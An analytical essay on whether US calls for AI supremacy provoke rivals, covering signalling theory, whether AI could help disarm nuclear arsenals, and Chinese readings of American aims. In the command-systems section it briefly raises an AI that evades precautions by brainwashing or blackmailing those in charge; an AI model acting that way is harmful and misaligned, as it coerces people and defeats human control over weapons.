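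Both peaceful and aggressive states have reason to call themselves peaceful, so a friendly statement does little to show which kind a state is. A harmless state has reason to avoid hostile statements because they can bring sanctions, new enemies or an attack.

The same nuclear plants can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Fuhrmann (2015), in the conference paper *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, argues that other governments will dismiss a promise to use such plants only for energy, since a state secretly building a bomb would promise the same. A state that says it wants the bomb is easier to believe, because saying so invites punishment. When the Shah of Iran said in 1974 that his country would certainly have nuclear weapons, he caused serious concern abroad about a programme that could otherwise have passed for a civilian one.

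A declared aim could clarify an AI programme's purpose in the same way. Data centres are as ambiguous as nuclear plants, and if the government paying for one says it wants military dominance, a foreign analyst has reason to choose the more alarming interpretation. But the Shah risked international punishment, while Americans who call for AI dominance risk very little, so by Fuhrmann's reasoning their words should be less convincing than his.

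Even statements that could harm the speaker may be insincere. Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president, said in 1961 that his country would obtain atomic weapons at any cost if Israel did, and Fuhrmann suggests that he may have been playing to the Egyptian public and other Arab leaders. Rosato writes in International Security that peaceful states sometimes try to look aggressive to scare off predators. The more often they do so, the less a rival can learn from a threatening speech.

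Fuhrmann also examined the historical record and found that states able to make bomb material were no more likely to become targets in military disputes if their leaders had publicly expressed interest in a bomb. They were more likely to become targets if their leaders were former rebels. This counts only partly against the idea that hostile declarations drive other states' behaviour, because an alarmed government might build more weapons of its own instead of starting a dispute.

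Hostile words may also carry more weight for psychological reasons. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Keren Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how British leaders judged Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. She argues that leaders who already distrust an adversary tend to take its hostile acts at face value but explain away even costly gestures of goodwill as tricks or products of economic need. A Chinese hawk who read Amodei's essays this way would take the phrase "superior foe" at face value and discount the offer to share AI's benefits.

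Yarhi-Milo also found that leaders and intelligence agencies rely on different evidence. Leaders give great weight to vivid information, especially their impressions from meeting foreign leaders, even when the other side gave up nothing to provide it. Intelligence agencies rely more on counts of weapons, which they have spent years learning to analyse. This suggests that a leader and an intelligence agency in the same government may weigh words and weapons differently. A president's post in capital letters could impress a rival's leader while the rival's intelligence service went on counting chips and missiles. This example extends Yarhi-Milo's argument, because she did not study public boasts of this kind.

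### Is talk of supremacy itself a provocation?

In *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* (Current Affairs, 2026), Nathan Robinson criticised Amodei for writing at length about the dangers of AI without discussing the security dilemma. He argued that Amodei's emphasis on hostility to China raises the risk of the spiral Amodei should want to avoid. The proposed "entente" of democracies reminded Robinson of the alliances before 1914, which turned a local conflict into a world war by drawing in every member. He also objected to sorting countries into democracies and autocracies, arguing that what matters to a neighbour is whether a country is aggressive abroad. He considers the American record on foreign aggression much worse than China's.

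Robinson's comparison of the two countries bears on the dispute even if readers reject it. If many foreign officials judge the American record as he does, they will start by putting the chance of aggression well above 20 percent, and each new declaration will confirm what they already believe. But Robinson cites no Chinese official who was alarmed by Amodei's essay. He also shares the suspicion that Amodei's predictions serve the interests of Amodei's company, and an official in Beijing could discount them for the same reason.

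Other critics object to "AGI realism", Aschenbrenner's name for his view that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead. They argue that a technology becomes a security threat partly because leaders describe it as one, and that treating every advance in AI as a threat could be self-fulfilling. The larger the lead a country says it needs, the harder its rivals will work to prevent it. They also doubt that the prize is worth the danger. In the 1990s, when American power had no equal, the United States could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons.

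Much of this criticism targets the policy as well as the words. If the United States sought a decisive lead without announcing it, Robinson would still object, and so would China once it noticed.

Defenders of supremacy talk reply that declared strength deters. Amodei's argument that democracies must "match and outclass" autocracies militarily belongs to this tradition. A rival does have to know about strength before it can be deterred by it, but threatened states do not have to give in. Trager describes how Kennedy and Khrushchev each threatened war over Berlin when they met in June 1961, and neither backed down. Khrushchev approved most of a KGB plan to tie down American forces elsewhere, and Kennedy began to consider a nuclear first strike more seriously. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 because it believed American threats and wanted to destroy the fleet before the war it expected.

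A deterrent threat also needs a condition. In Trager's model, a state threatens to fight if its rival takes a particular action, and promises not to if the rival refrains. Germany's 1876 warning worked like this, since Russia could avoid a fight by leaving Austria alone. A declaration that America will dominate AI gives China no comparable action to refrain from. Amodei's 2024 offer comes closer, because it includes a reward for giving up the contest, but a rival would have to accept permanent inferiority to receive it.

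Another reply is that silence would be worse, because rivals would see the data centres and assume the worst. Trager offers some support for this. In his model, a state ready to fight may keep quiet to catch its enemy unprepared, and war can follow even though the enemy would have given way if warned. In his simulated crises, conflict was less likely when states could communicate in this way.

Whether silence is alarming depends on which states tend to keep quiet. In the earlier example, where aggressive states made declarations 90 percent of the time and fearful ones 60 percent, a rival that heard nothing would lower its estimate of the chance that the other state was aggressive from 20 percent to about 6. If aggressive states instead declared their plans only 30 percent of the time, while fearful states still declared theirs 60 percent of the time, a declaration would lower the estimate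 to about 11 percent and silence would raise it to about 30. Rosato thinks all great powers follow the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping's advice to conceal their capacities and plans until they are ready to act. An official who shares that belief might worry more about the classified annex to Hegseth's memo than about his public promise of military AI dominance.

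## Could AI disarm a nuclear state, and why do small arsenals feel the threat first?

Aschenbrenner claims that whoever leads in superintelligence could destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent. If he is wrong, nuclear-armed states have less to fear from American AI ambitions, although they may not know it.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, described three ways to undermine a nuclear deterrent. An attacker could find and destroy every weapon in what strategists call a "splendid first strike", disable the command systems that carry a launch order, or build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation. These methods reinforce one another, because an attacker with good defences can miss a few missiles in its first strike and still stop the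 retaliation, and one that delays the launch order has more time to find the missiles.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Radar works poorly in seawater, so navies mostly listen for them. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater.

Winter-Levy thinks AI could help find submarines by combining faint clues that people would miss. Sonar picks up sound, magnetic sensors detect the disturbance a steel hull causes, and radar satellites may see the slight wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, imagines a more ambitious system in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). A dense constellation of radar satellites would look for wakes, while other satellites fired pulses of light into the sea. Light of the right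 frequency can reveal even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, but only in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine.

Such methods could arrive much sooner than navies expect if AI speeds up research. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. The field would then make a century's progress by 2040. At that point, the last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines that the United States plans to build would not yet have been deployed, but the science would already be fifty years ahead of where it would otherwise have been when that submarine retired.

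This scenario is a thought experiment rather than a forecast, but Pruet and colleagues suggest one way it could begin. Superconducting sensors are very good at detecting metal hulls, and superconductors that work at higher temperatures would make them more practical at sea. AI is starting to help scientists look for such materials, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

Even with better sensors, an attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment, because a single boat may carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender can confuse the search by jamming signals or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia and China generally keep their submarines near home, where they can protect them with their own sensors. Winter-Levy cited a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another twenty years. That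 estimate would be less reassuring if research went ten times faster, because twenty years of progress in sensing would then take two. Progress in hiding submarines might also speed up, but only for countries with AI good enough to help.

Submarines have been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but according to Winter-Levy, the American advantage never came close to allowing a splendid first strike because the Soviets had many other weapons.

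China and Russia also carry missiles on large trucks, which they hide under netting and bridges and in tunnels. The United States probably already collects more data on these launchers than its analysts can read, and AI is good at finding patterns in large collections of images. In most public models of an attack, the attacker bombards the area around a launcher with nuclear warheads. AI that narrows the search would therefore reduce the number of warheads required. The defender could enlarge the area again by driving the trucks faster, and could add decoys.

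Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, thinks AI may help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his argument that AI could improve military deception and act as a "fog of war machine". Geist also argues that perhaps no computer could combine many unreliable sensor readings well enough for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy shares most of Geist's doubts but is not sure he would go that far.

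### Disrupting command systems

A state that cannot transmit a launch order has lost its deterrent, at least for a while, so governments build many overlapping systems. The American network has more than 150, including satellites, radars and mobile command centres. Some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where they would probably survive a direct nuclear hit. AI would make little difference to these bunkers, because they are hard to destroy rather than hard to find.

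Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and the hardest to assess. Pimpale thinks outright hacking of early-warning systems is unlikely. But Anthropic's Mythos model has shown that AI can discover software vulnerabilities, and he suggests an attacker could use such flaws to delay the systems or make their operators trust them less.

James Fearon disagrees that any of this would produce a dependable disarming strike. He gives his reasons in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. States can disconnect their command systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now, and they can combine strong encryption with printed tables of random codes for messages that must travel by radio.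 Fearon also considers an AI that gets around these precautions by brainwashing or blackmailing the people in charge. He isn't sure what anyone could do about that, but he doubts nuclear weapons would then be among the world's five biggest problems.

An attacker also could not test its methods on the real network, because the test might look like the start of a war. Even a successful attack on a command system might only delay retaliation. British submarine captains carry a letter from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if an attack destroyed its leadership.

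### Stopping the missiles that survive

A missile flies between the United States and Russia or China in about half an hour, at up to 20 times the speed of sound. AI could help a defender predict its path, tell warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. In Situational Awareness, he cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles. Defenders stopped about 99 percent of them, but if the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, about three would still have gotten through.

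Israel is also small, and long-range missiles are harder to stop than most of the weapons fired at it. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Interceptors in space could hit a rocket while it was still climbing, before it released any decoys, but they would have to cover the whole planet because a launch could come from anywhere. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, estimates that reliably destroying one of North Korea's Hwasong-18 missiles would take more than 1,600 interceptors. An enemy could overwhelm such a system by firing many missiles at once from a few places.

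Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's country in advance, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes.

### Would AI make a disarming strike affordable?

Pimpale accepts that nobody could carry out a disarming strike today, but he attributes this to cost rather than physics. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with what the other side must spend to neutralise it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so missiles are the better investment. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, interceptors would become the better investment.

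The figures in Pimpale's example are only illustrative, but they assume a hundredfold drop in the interceptor's price, which is more than he forecasts. He thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, which would reduce the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's.

His evidence from two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, also points to smaller savings. They spend 31 to 51 percent of their money on making products and providing launches, and the rest on research and administration. If AI made all research and administration free, their total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold saving would also require large cuts in production costs. Pimpale expects some cuts there, because many production workers are engineers and because the prices of some components reflect design and testing more than materials.

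The attacker would also need time to build its weapons. Fearon points out that a brilliant weapon design has to pass through factories, budgets and military training, with thousands of decisions and disagreements. A rival would see satellites going up and interceptors coming off production lines, and could respond before they were ready. Once they were ready, a disarming strike would still depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse together, and Fearon cannot see how even a very capable AI could estimate the strike's chance of success.

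Winter-Levy said the outcome depends on whether a country can turn progress in AI into military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. If it can, its rivals face a temporary "window of vulnerability". The most worrying windows might be invisible. For example, an intelligence agency might suddenly be able to locate mobile launchers by applying a much better AI to images it already had, without building anything that would warn the launchers' owner.

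The sceptics have the stronger argument when they doubt that AI could reliably disarm a large nuclear power. But much of their argument depends on the defender having the money, skill and time to respond, and small nuclear states may lack all three.

### The arithmetic of survival

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much the size of an arsenal matters. Suppose that an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of a rival's launchers, independently of the others, and that each surviving launcher fires one warhead.

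If each launcher independently had a 5 percent chance of surviving, a state with 50 launchers would have 2.5 survivors on average and a 7.7 percent chance (0.95^50) of having none. A state with 500 launchers would have 25 survivors on average, and its chance of having none would be less than one in a hundred billion.

If the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher rose from 95 to 99 percent, the chance of destroying all of them would rise to about 60 percent for the state with 50 launchers but stay under 1 percent for the state with 500. The same improvement can therefore put a small arsenal in serious danger while leaving a large one secure.

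Missile defence has a similar effect. If the strike destroys 95 percent of the launchers, and the attacker's defences then stop 80 percent of the warheads fired by the rest, each launcher has a 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 percent chance of getting a warhead through. This gives the attacker the same protection as a strike that destroys 99 percent of the launchers, with no defences.

| Strike and defence | 50 launchers: average number of warheads that get through | 50 launchers: chance of none | 500 launchers: average number of warheads that get through | 500 launchers: chance of none |
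|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% destroyed, no defence | 2.5 | 7.7% | 25 | Almost zero |
| 99% destroyed, no defence | 0.5 | 60% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 95% destroyed, defence stops 80% of survivors | 0.5 | 60% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 99% destroyed, defence stops 80% of survivors | 0.1 | 90% | 1 | 37% |

All these results assume that launchers survive or fail independently. But they may share a weakness, such as a radio link that an enemy can block or a radar signature that reveals every truck. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the attacker has found a flaw that exposes the whole force. The chance of no survivors is then at least 10 percent, whether the state has 50 launchers or 5,000. A state can reduce this risk by keeping different kinds of weapon, but not by building more of the same launcher.

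A failure shared across targets can also ruin an attack. If one kind of decoy works against the attacker's AI, it may work everywhere at once. An attacker that estimates a 10 percent chance of such a failure cannot be more than about 90 percent confident of success, however well its missiles work. AI may make this worse, because a single model might process the images for every target.

### Lieber and Press on counterforce

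Even before anyone proposed using AGI against nuclear forces, scholars disagreed about whether those forces could survive an attack. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that better technology was making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. They recommended that the United States improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal.

The Belfer Center policy brief *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* reports that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. If the United States had fired one such warhead at each of 200 silos, it could have expected to destroy 18 in 1985 and 180 in 2017. With two warheads per silo at the 2017 rate, two silos would survive on average, assuming the warheads' chances of success were independent.

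Better guidance was largely responsible for this change, so it would worry a foreign planner even without AI.

Lieber and Press also thought that improved sensors were making submarines and mobile missiles easier to find. In an exchange published as *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder et al., 2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines were at risk. Weaker countries' forces could still be becoming vulnerable even if American ones are not. Lieber and Press expected the gap between strong and weak nuclear states to widen.

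### How many surviving warheads are enough?

Whether 2.5 surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack is a political question. Most academic deterrence theorists think the size of the surviving force hardly matters, because even a small retaliation would be a catastrophe. On this view, an attacker that could destroy 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would gain nothing useful. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence research institute NIDS, reports that optimists think even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly.

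Supporters of damage limitation disagree. Glaser and Fetter (2016) define it as the ability to meaningfully reduce the harm an enemy could do in an all-out nuclear war, by destroying its weapons before launch and intercepting many of the rest. Supporters think losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Winter-Levy said that damage limitation has long been American policy, so a rival need not imagine a perfect first strike to believe that the United States is aiming at its weapons.

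American officials have in the past set a high standard for how much retaliation is enough. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, wanted to be able to destroy at least a fifth of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry after absorbing an attack. His analysts thought this would take 200 one-megaton warheads. According to later estimates that included the fires nuclear explosions start, 40 such warheads could kill a fifth of the American population. The 25 surviving warheads from an arsenal of 500 would fall short of McNamara's standard even if each carried a megaton, but it is hard to imagine a president accepting the loss of 25 cities.

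Glaser and Fetter concluded that the United States should not try to preserve its ability to limit damage from China. They doubted that this ability would last as China deployed more mobile missiles, and they thought it had little value because American and allied conventional forces could deter a large Chinese attack. They also warned that pursuing it would give both sides reasons to act quickly in a crisis and could strengthen China's belief that the United States was determined to dominate East Asia.

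Wu Riqiang, a Chinese nuclear scholar, has shown that a state can live for a long time without a secure deterrent. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modelled a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in every case. China still kept its force small for decades. Wu (2019) attributed this to a belief in the taboo against using nuclear weapons and to a preference for political control over survivability. He also thought it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level.

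China relied instead on what Wu calls "first strike uncertainty", meaning that an enemy could not be confident of destroying its whole arsenal. But some uncertainty is not always enough. Wu recalls in *Certainty of Uncertainty* that the Soviet Union made nuclear threats against China in 1969, when China already had nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders did not feel confident until the mid-1980s, when their missile units became able to launch independently.

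Wu's work suggests that not every vulnerable nuclear state panics. China was more vulnerable in 1984 than many theorists would have thought tolerable, but it did not respond by building thousands of missiles.

### Why a fear does not have to be well founded

Fearon's argument shows why a sensible attacker should hesitate, but a defender cannot count on its enemy being sensible. An American president might believe an AI system's mistaken report that it had located every missile. The defender also knows little about the attacker's intelligence on its weapons, so it cannot be sure how vulnerable they are.

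Even a small chance of an AI breakthrough can become the main danger to a small arsenal. Suppose a state with 50 launchers thinks an attacker would have an 80 percent chance of destroying each one. It would expect ten to survive, and the chance of losing all 50 would be about one in 70,000. If it then came to suspect a 10 percent chance that the attacker's AI had secretly raised the figure to 99 percent, the chance of losing all 50 would rise to about 6 percent. For a state with 500 launchers, the same suspicion would put the chance of losing them all at less than one in a thousand.

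In this example the state is 90 percent sure that no breakthrough has happened, and it may well be right, but it would still have good reason to act. Declared aims could make a breakthrough seem more likely, for instance by raising the state's estimate from 2 percent to 10. Lalwani recommended that governments speak carefully about racing to advanced AI or being first to a "wonder weapon", because such talk could worsen nuclear competition.

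Several analysts agree that beliefs alone could be dangerous. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what the technology can really do. Pimpale expects states to expand their arsenals and allow less time for decisions even before anyone has built the systems he describes. These are predictions, and Wu's history of China gives reason to doubt that every state would behave this way.

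The precautions can be dangerous. Winter-Levy noted that trucks carrying nuclear missiles have more accidents if they drive faster. A state that fears interception may communicate less with its forces. Driving faster, communicating less and letting more people order a launch all make a disarming strike harder but accidents more likely.

### North Korea

North Korea has more to lose from such a strike than most nuclear states. Fearon notes that it has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 percent of America's, and that before nuclear weapons such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive. Its arsenal now protects it from invasion. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea have a combined economy about a thousand times larger than North Korea's, yet can do little to coerce it.

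*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* judges that the United States probably could not disarm China even with a large lead, because China has its own AI industry and could keep strengthening its forces. It considers smaller nuclear states much easier to disarm because they have fewer warheads and less varied forces, and they depend more on other countries, as North Korea does on China for coal and food.

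Such a state has strong reasons to use its weapons before it loses them. According to Defense Priorities, an American think tank, some observers believe that small nuclear states have an incentive to "go early and go massively" in a crisis.

North Korea wrote part of this reasoning into law in September 2022. The law requires an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces. It also permits nuclear use if an attack on the country's leaders appears imminent. The law could discourage an attack on Kim Jong Un, but it also makes a false report of an attack more dangerous.

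The law is good evidence that North Korea's leaders fear losing their command system, but they adopted it nearly two years before Aschenbrenner published Situational Awareness, so it doesn't show that American talk of AI supremacy frightened them. CNAS (2022), a report from the Center for a New American Security, another American think tank, describes Kim's nuclear goals as remarkably consistent and says that he had already achieved most of the steps he set out at a party congress. If North Korea now builds more missiles, it may simply be carrying out that plan.

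### Pakistan and India

Pakistan's arsenal is mainly a response to India, so an American advantage in AI would threaten it most directly if India gained access to the technology. Better analysis of satellite images could help India look for Pakistani mobile launchers, for example. Pakistan could respond by adding launchers or dispersing them earlier in a crisis, which would make them harder for its government to control.

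American ambitions could also affect South Asia through China, even if no South Asian official believes that the United States wants to disarm their country. Bommakanti and Desai (2021), in *China’s Nuclear Ambiguity and its Implications for India*, wrote that rivalry with the United States was compelling China to rethink the capabilities it needs for deterrence. India has to live beside any forces that China builds in response, even if they are meant for the United States, and Pakistan may then react to whatever India does.

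Bommakanti and Desai, both Indian analysts, wrote about American pressure on China three years before the declarations at issue. Their work supports the idea that nuclear competition spreads from one pair of rivals to another, but it cannot show how India's government reads American statements about AI. The case for Pakistani alarm likewise rests on Pakistan's arsenal and its rivalry with India, not on what Pakistani officials have said about American AI.

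### Britain and France

Britain and France are American allies and have little reason to fear an American first strike. But both depend heavily on submarines. France also has air-launched nuclear missiles, while Britain has no other nuclear weapons. Britain normally keeps one missile submarine at sea, so an enemy that found that boat and struck the others in port could eliminate its whole deterrent.

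For these two countries, the danger would come from the spread of a technology, not from American intentions. If American researchers used AI to make submarines easier to find, and Russia copied or stole the method, Britain could lose the secrecy its deterrent depends on. Pruet and colleagues count three NATO countries, along with Russia, that rely on hidden missile submarines. An American breakthrough in finding such submarines could leave the United States and its closest allies less secure, even if it worked as intended against their enemies.

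## How do Chinese officials and strategists read American aims?

Americans who call for AI supremacy most often have China in mind as the rival. Those in China who have responded publicly differ greatly in authority. Xi Jinping and his ministers can commit the country, but they say little in public about how AI might affect nuclear weapons. Researchers at military institutes write in detail about threats to China's missiles, but they do not make policy. University scholars have even less authority, but they usually cite their sources, so readers can check what alarmed them.

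### What Xi and his ministers have said

In July 2026 Xi told a national AI conference that AI must always remain under human control. He then objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI policy and to any country putting its own safety ahead of everyone else's, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted in Mint. The article described this as a veiled attack on American bans on selling advanced chips to China. Xi was describing a security dilemma, but he was complaining about trade restrictions, not a threat to China's missiles, and he did not name an American speech or strategy.

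An American official could easily distrust Xi's own words. Xi also chaired a meeting on military uses of AI that month (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026). China has not endorsed the declarations issued by REAIM, a series of international conferences on the responsible military use of AI, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026).

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in a state media article on 13 September 2026 that foreign adversaries could exploit AI. The dangers he listed included threats to Communist Party rule, critical infrastructure, data security and the military. His concerns extended beyond weapons, which is unsurprising because he runs China's main civilian intelligence service.

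The next day, a Foreign Ministry spokesman dismissed American calls to slow down AI as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival. Two days earlier, Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the world, and that the United States should keep its chip controls and take other steps to slow China. The spokesman came closer than Xi or Chen to answering the head of an American company, but he was objecting to an attempt to slow China's progress, not to a plan to disarm it. He was also reacting to a call for restraint, which many Americans would have expected to be reassuring.

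The Chinese government has complained more directly about nuclear threats in its November 2025 arms-control white paper. In a passage quoted by the Arms Control Association, an American group, the government accuses the United States of "reinforcing its nuclear deterrence and war-fighting capabilities" and of deliberately blurring the line between missile defence and strategic offence. The white paper calls these "severe threats" to strategic stability. By describing the blurring as deliberate, the government was making a claim about American intentions, but it based that claim on weapons.

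Chinese nuclear experts and political leaders also understand "strategic stability" differently. Zhao (2024) explains in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* that many of the experts use the term as Western experts do, for a relationship in which each side can retaliate and neither gains by striking first. The political leaders apply it to the whole US-China relationship. To them, it means above all that the United States accepts the legitimacy of China's political system, coexists peacefully with China and respects what they call its core interests.

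If Zhao is right, the American statements that most disturb Chinese leaders may not be about weapons. In a 2024 essay, Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power and the Soviet Union broke up. A party leader might find that more threatening than a technical claim about submarines. This is an inference, because none of the officials quoted here mentioned the essay.

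### What military researchers fear

On 23 November 2026, Chris Buckley, chief China correspondent of *The New York Times*, published a review of recent Chinese writing on AI and nuclear weapons. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Buckley examined more than 100 Chinese studies by military and civilian researchers and interviewed experts and former American officials. The researchers mainly fear that AI could help American forces find, track and strike Chinese missiles faster, leaving China too few to retaliate.

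Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, China's top military research academy, warned in a review that the United States could make nuclear decisions in 90 seconds or less, rather than the traditional 15 to 30 minutes, by building AI and other technologies into its decision systems. udn's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a Taiwanese account of the review, describes this as a hypothetical scenario, so it is not evidence that the United States can do this now or has decided to try.

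Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told Buckley he thinks Chinese strategists fear that AI would let the United States attack as soon as any weapon left its hiding place or began to move.

A rough calculation shows how much a faster decision would help an attacker. Suppose a mobile launcher leaves its tunnel at 60 kilometres an hour, the Americans see it once and then lose it, and their missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. If they need 30 minutes to decide, the launcher could be anywhere within 60 kilometres of where they saw it by the time the missile lands. If they need only 90 seconds, it could be anywhere within 31.5 kilometres, and the area they have to hit is a little over a quarter as large. Even then, the launcher would still be hard to hit.

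The time saved matters far more if the weapon is already near the launcher. If a drone could reach the launcher in three minutes, cutting the decision from 30 minutes to 90 seconds would reduce the distance the launcher could move before the drone arrived from 33 kilometres to 4.5, and the area it could be in more than fiftyfold. The 90-second claim is therefore most alarming when combined with sensors and weapons close to China's launchers. A president could also use a faster decision system to respond to incoming missiles, and that use would threaten China's second-strike capability much less.

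Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), told Buckley that such risks matter considerably in China's strategic thinking. According to udn, he said China had to judge whether the United States might, in extreme circumstances, use AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence to weaken China's ability to retaliate. Sun is a civilian scholar and Brown is an American, so neither has first-hand knowledge of what Chinese commanders believe. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security said the American lead in advanced chips increases the worry.

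Some of the military studies are about the uses and risks of AI rather than American plans. Researchers have studied how AI could help the Rocket Force, which controls most of China's nuclear missiles, get its ballistic and hypersonic missiles past enemy defences. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* reports that two Chinese military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command. That danger would exist even if the United States had no hostile plans.

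Buckley's review is limited evidence of Chinese policy. La Nouvelle Tribune points out that the review reports fears without showing that AI can already find Chinese missiles, especially hidden or moving ones, and that it contains no official statement from the Chinese government. A collection of 100 studies on this subject also cannot show how many Chinese officers share the fear, since officers who do not worry about AI have less reason to write about it. A serious foreign threat may also help Chinese military researchers justify their budgets, as it does for their American counterparts.

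### The fear is older than the declarations

In June 2025, the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, published *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* in its China Brief. It traces Chinese concern about AI and nuclear survivability through articles from several years earlier. In 2021, analysts at the National University of Defense Technology warned that AI-assisted cyberattacks could paralyse nuclear weapons systems very quickly. The victim might struggle to identify the attacker in time and feel pressed to use its weapons, especially if it had adopted launch on warning.

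The same year, an opinion article in the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), warned that drone swarms might penetrate China's air defences and strike its nuclear forces first, giving the attacker "unilaterally assured destruction". The phrase contrasts with mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

Some Chinese experts already worried about attacks that did not involve AI. In 2018 Zhang Yan, of the PLA's National Defense University, wrote that accurate long-range conventional weapons could threaten an adversary's nuclear forces. Other analysts cited the Bush and Obama administrations' cyberattacks on North Korea's nuclear programme as an example of what China might face.

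Zhang's article and the two from 2021 appeared three to six years before Aschenbrenner published Situational Awareness, so American talk of AGI cannot have created the fear of an AI-assisted disarming strike. It could have made that fear worse, but showing that would require evidence that Chinese thinking changed after 2024.

The experts also disagreed about how serious the threat was. According to China Brief, some argued in 2020 that drones with conventional explosives could not destroy reinforced silos and had shorter ranges than ballistic missiles. They thought mountains and caves would protect mobile launchers, and that the ocean was too large for anyone to deploy enough underwater drones to search it for submarines. AI has improved greatly since then, but better software does not increase the amount of explosive a small drone can carry.

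Others thought the sea offered China less protection. A scholar at the University of International Relations in Beijing wrote in December 2024 that China has fewer missile submarines than some other nuclear powers and that they perform worse. AI that makes submarines easier to find would therefore hurt China more than the United States.

### The evidence that Ding and Jiang cite

In March 2025, the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a Chinese think tank, published one of the most detailed civilian studies, *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* (Ding and Jiang, 2025). Ding and Jiang start from the position that Washington is building AI into its arsenal, and letting it spread from conventional to nuclear forces, to preserve its "military superiority and hegemony".

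In the full Chinese text, Ding and Jiang cite mostly military programmes as evidence for this view. They go through the steps of an attack, from finding a target to hitting it, and then discuss missile defence.

| Task | American evidence cited | Feared effect |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Project Maven, which analyses video; software from the University of Missouri that spots suspected Chinese air-defence sites; stealth drones that drop hidden sensors; reported secret work on predicting missile launches | Missile bases and submarines become easier to find |
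| Deciding | The military's Global Information Dominance Experiments; upgrades to a system that sends orders to nuclear and conventional air units | Commanders rely on AI that may misread a crisis |
| Striking | AI upgrades to F-35 fighters; the new B-21 bomber; a drone that refuels fighters in flight | American weapons get past Chinese defences more easily |
| Intercepting | Machine learning at the Missile Defense Agency; Pathfinder, which analyses data from northern warning sensors | Fewer Chinese missiles get through |

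Ding and Jiang argue that better American weapons, a weaker Chinese second strike and stronger American defences would combine to increase the advantage of attacking first, and with it the danger of nuclear war in a crisis. China would then have to respond by making its missiles more mobile and better hidden, and by developing ways to disrupt American surveillance and command systems. They call the result a spiral and a security dilemma.

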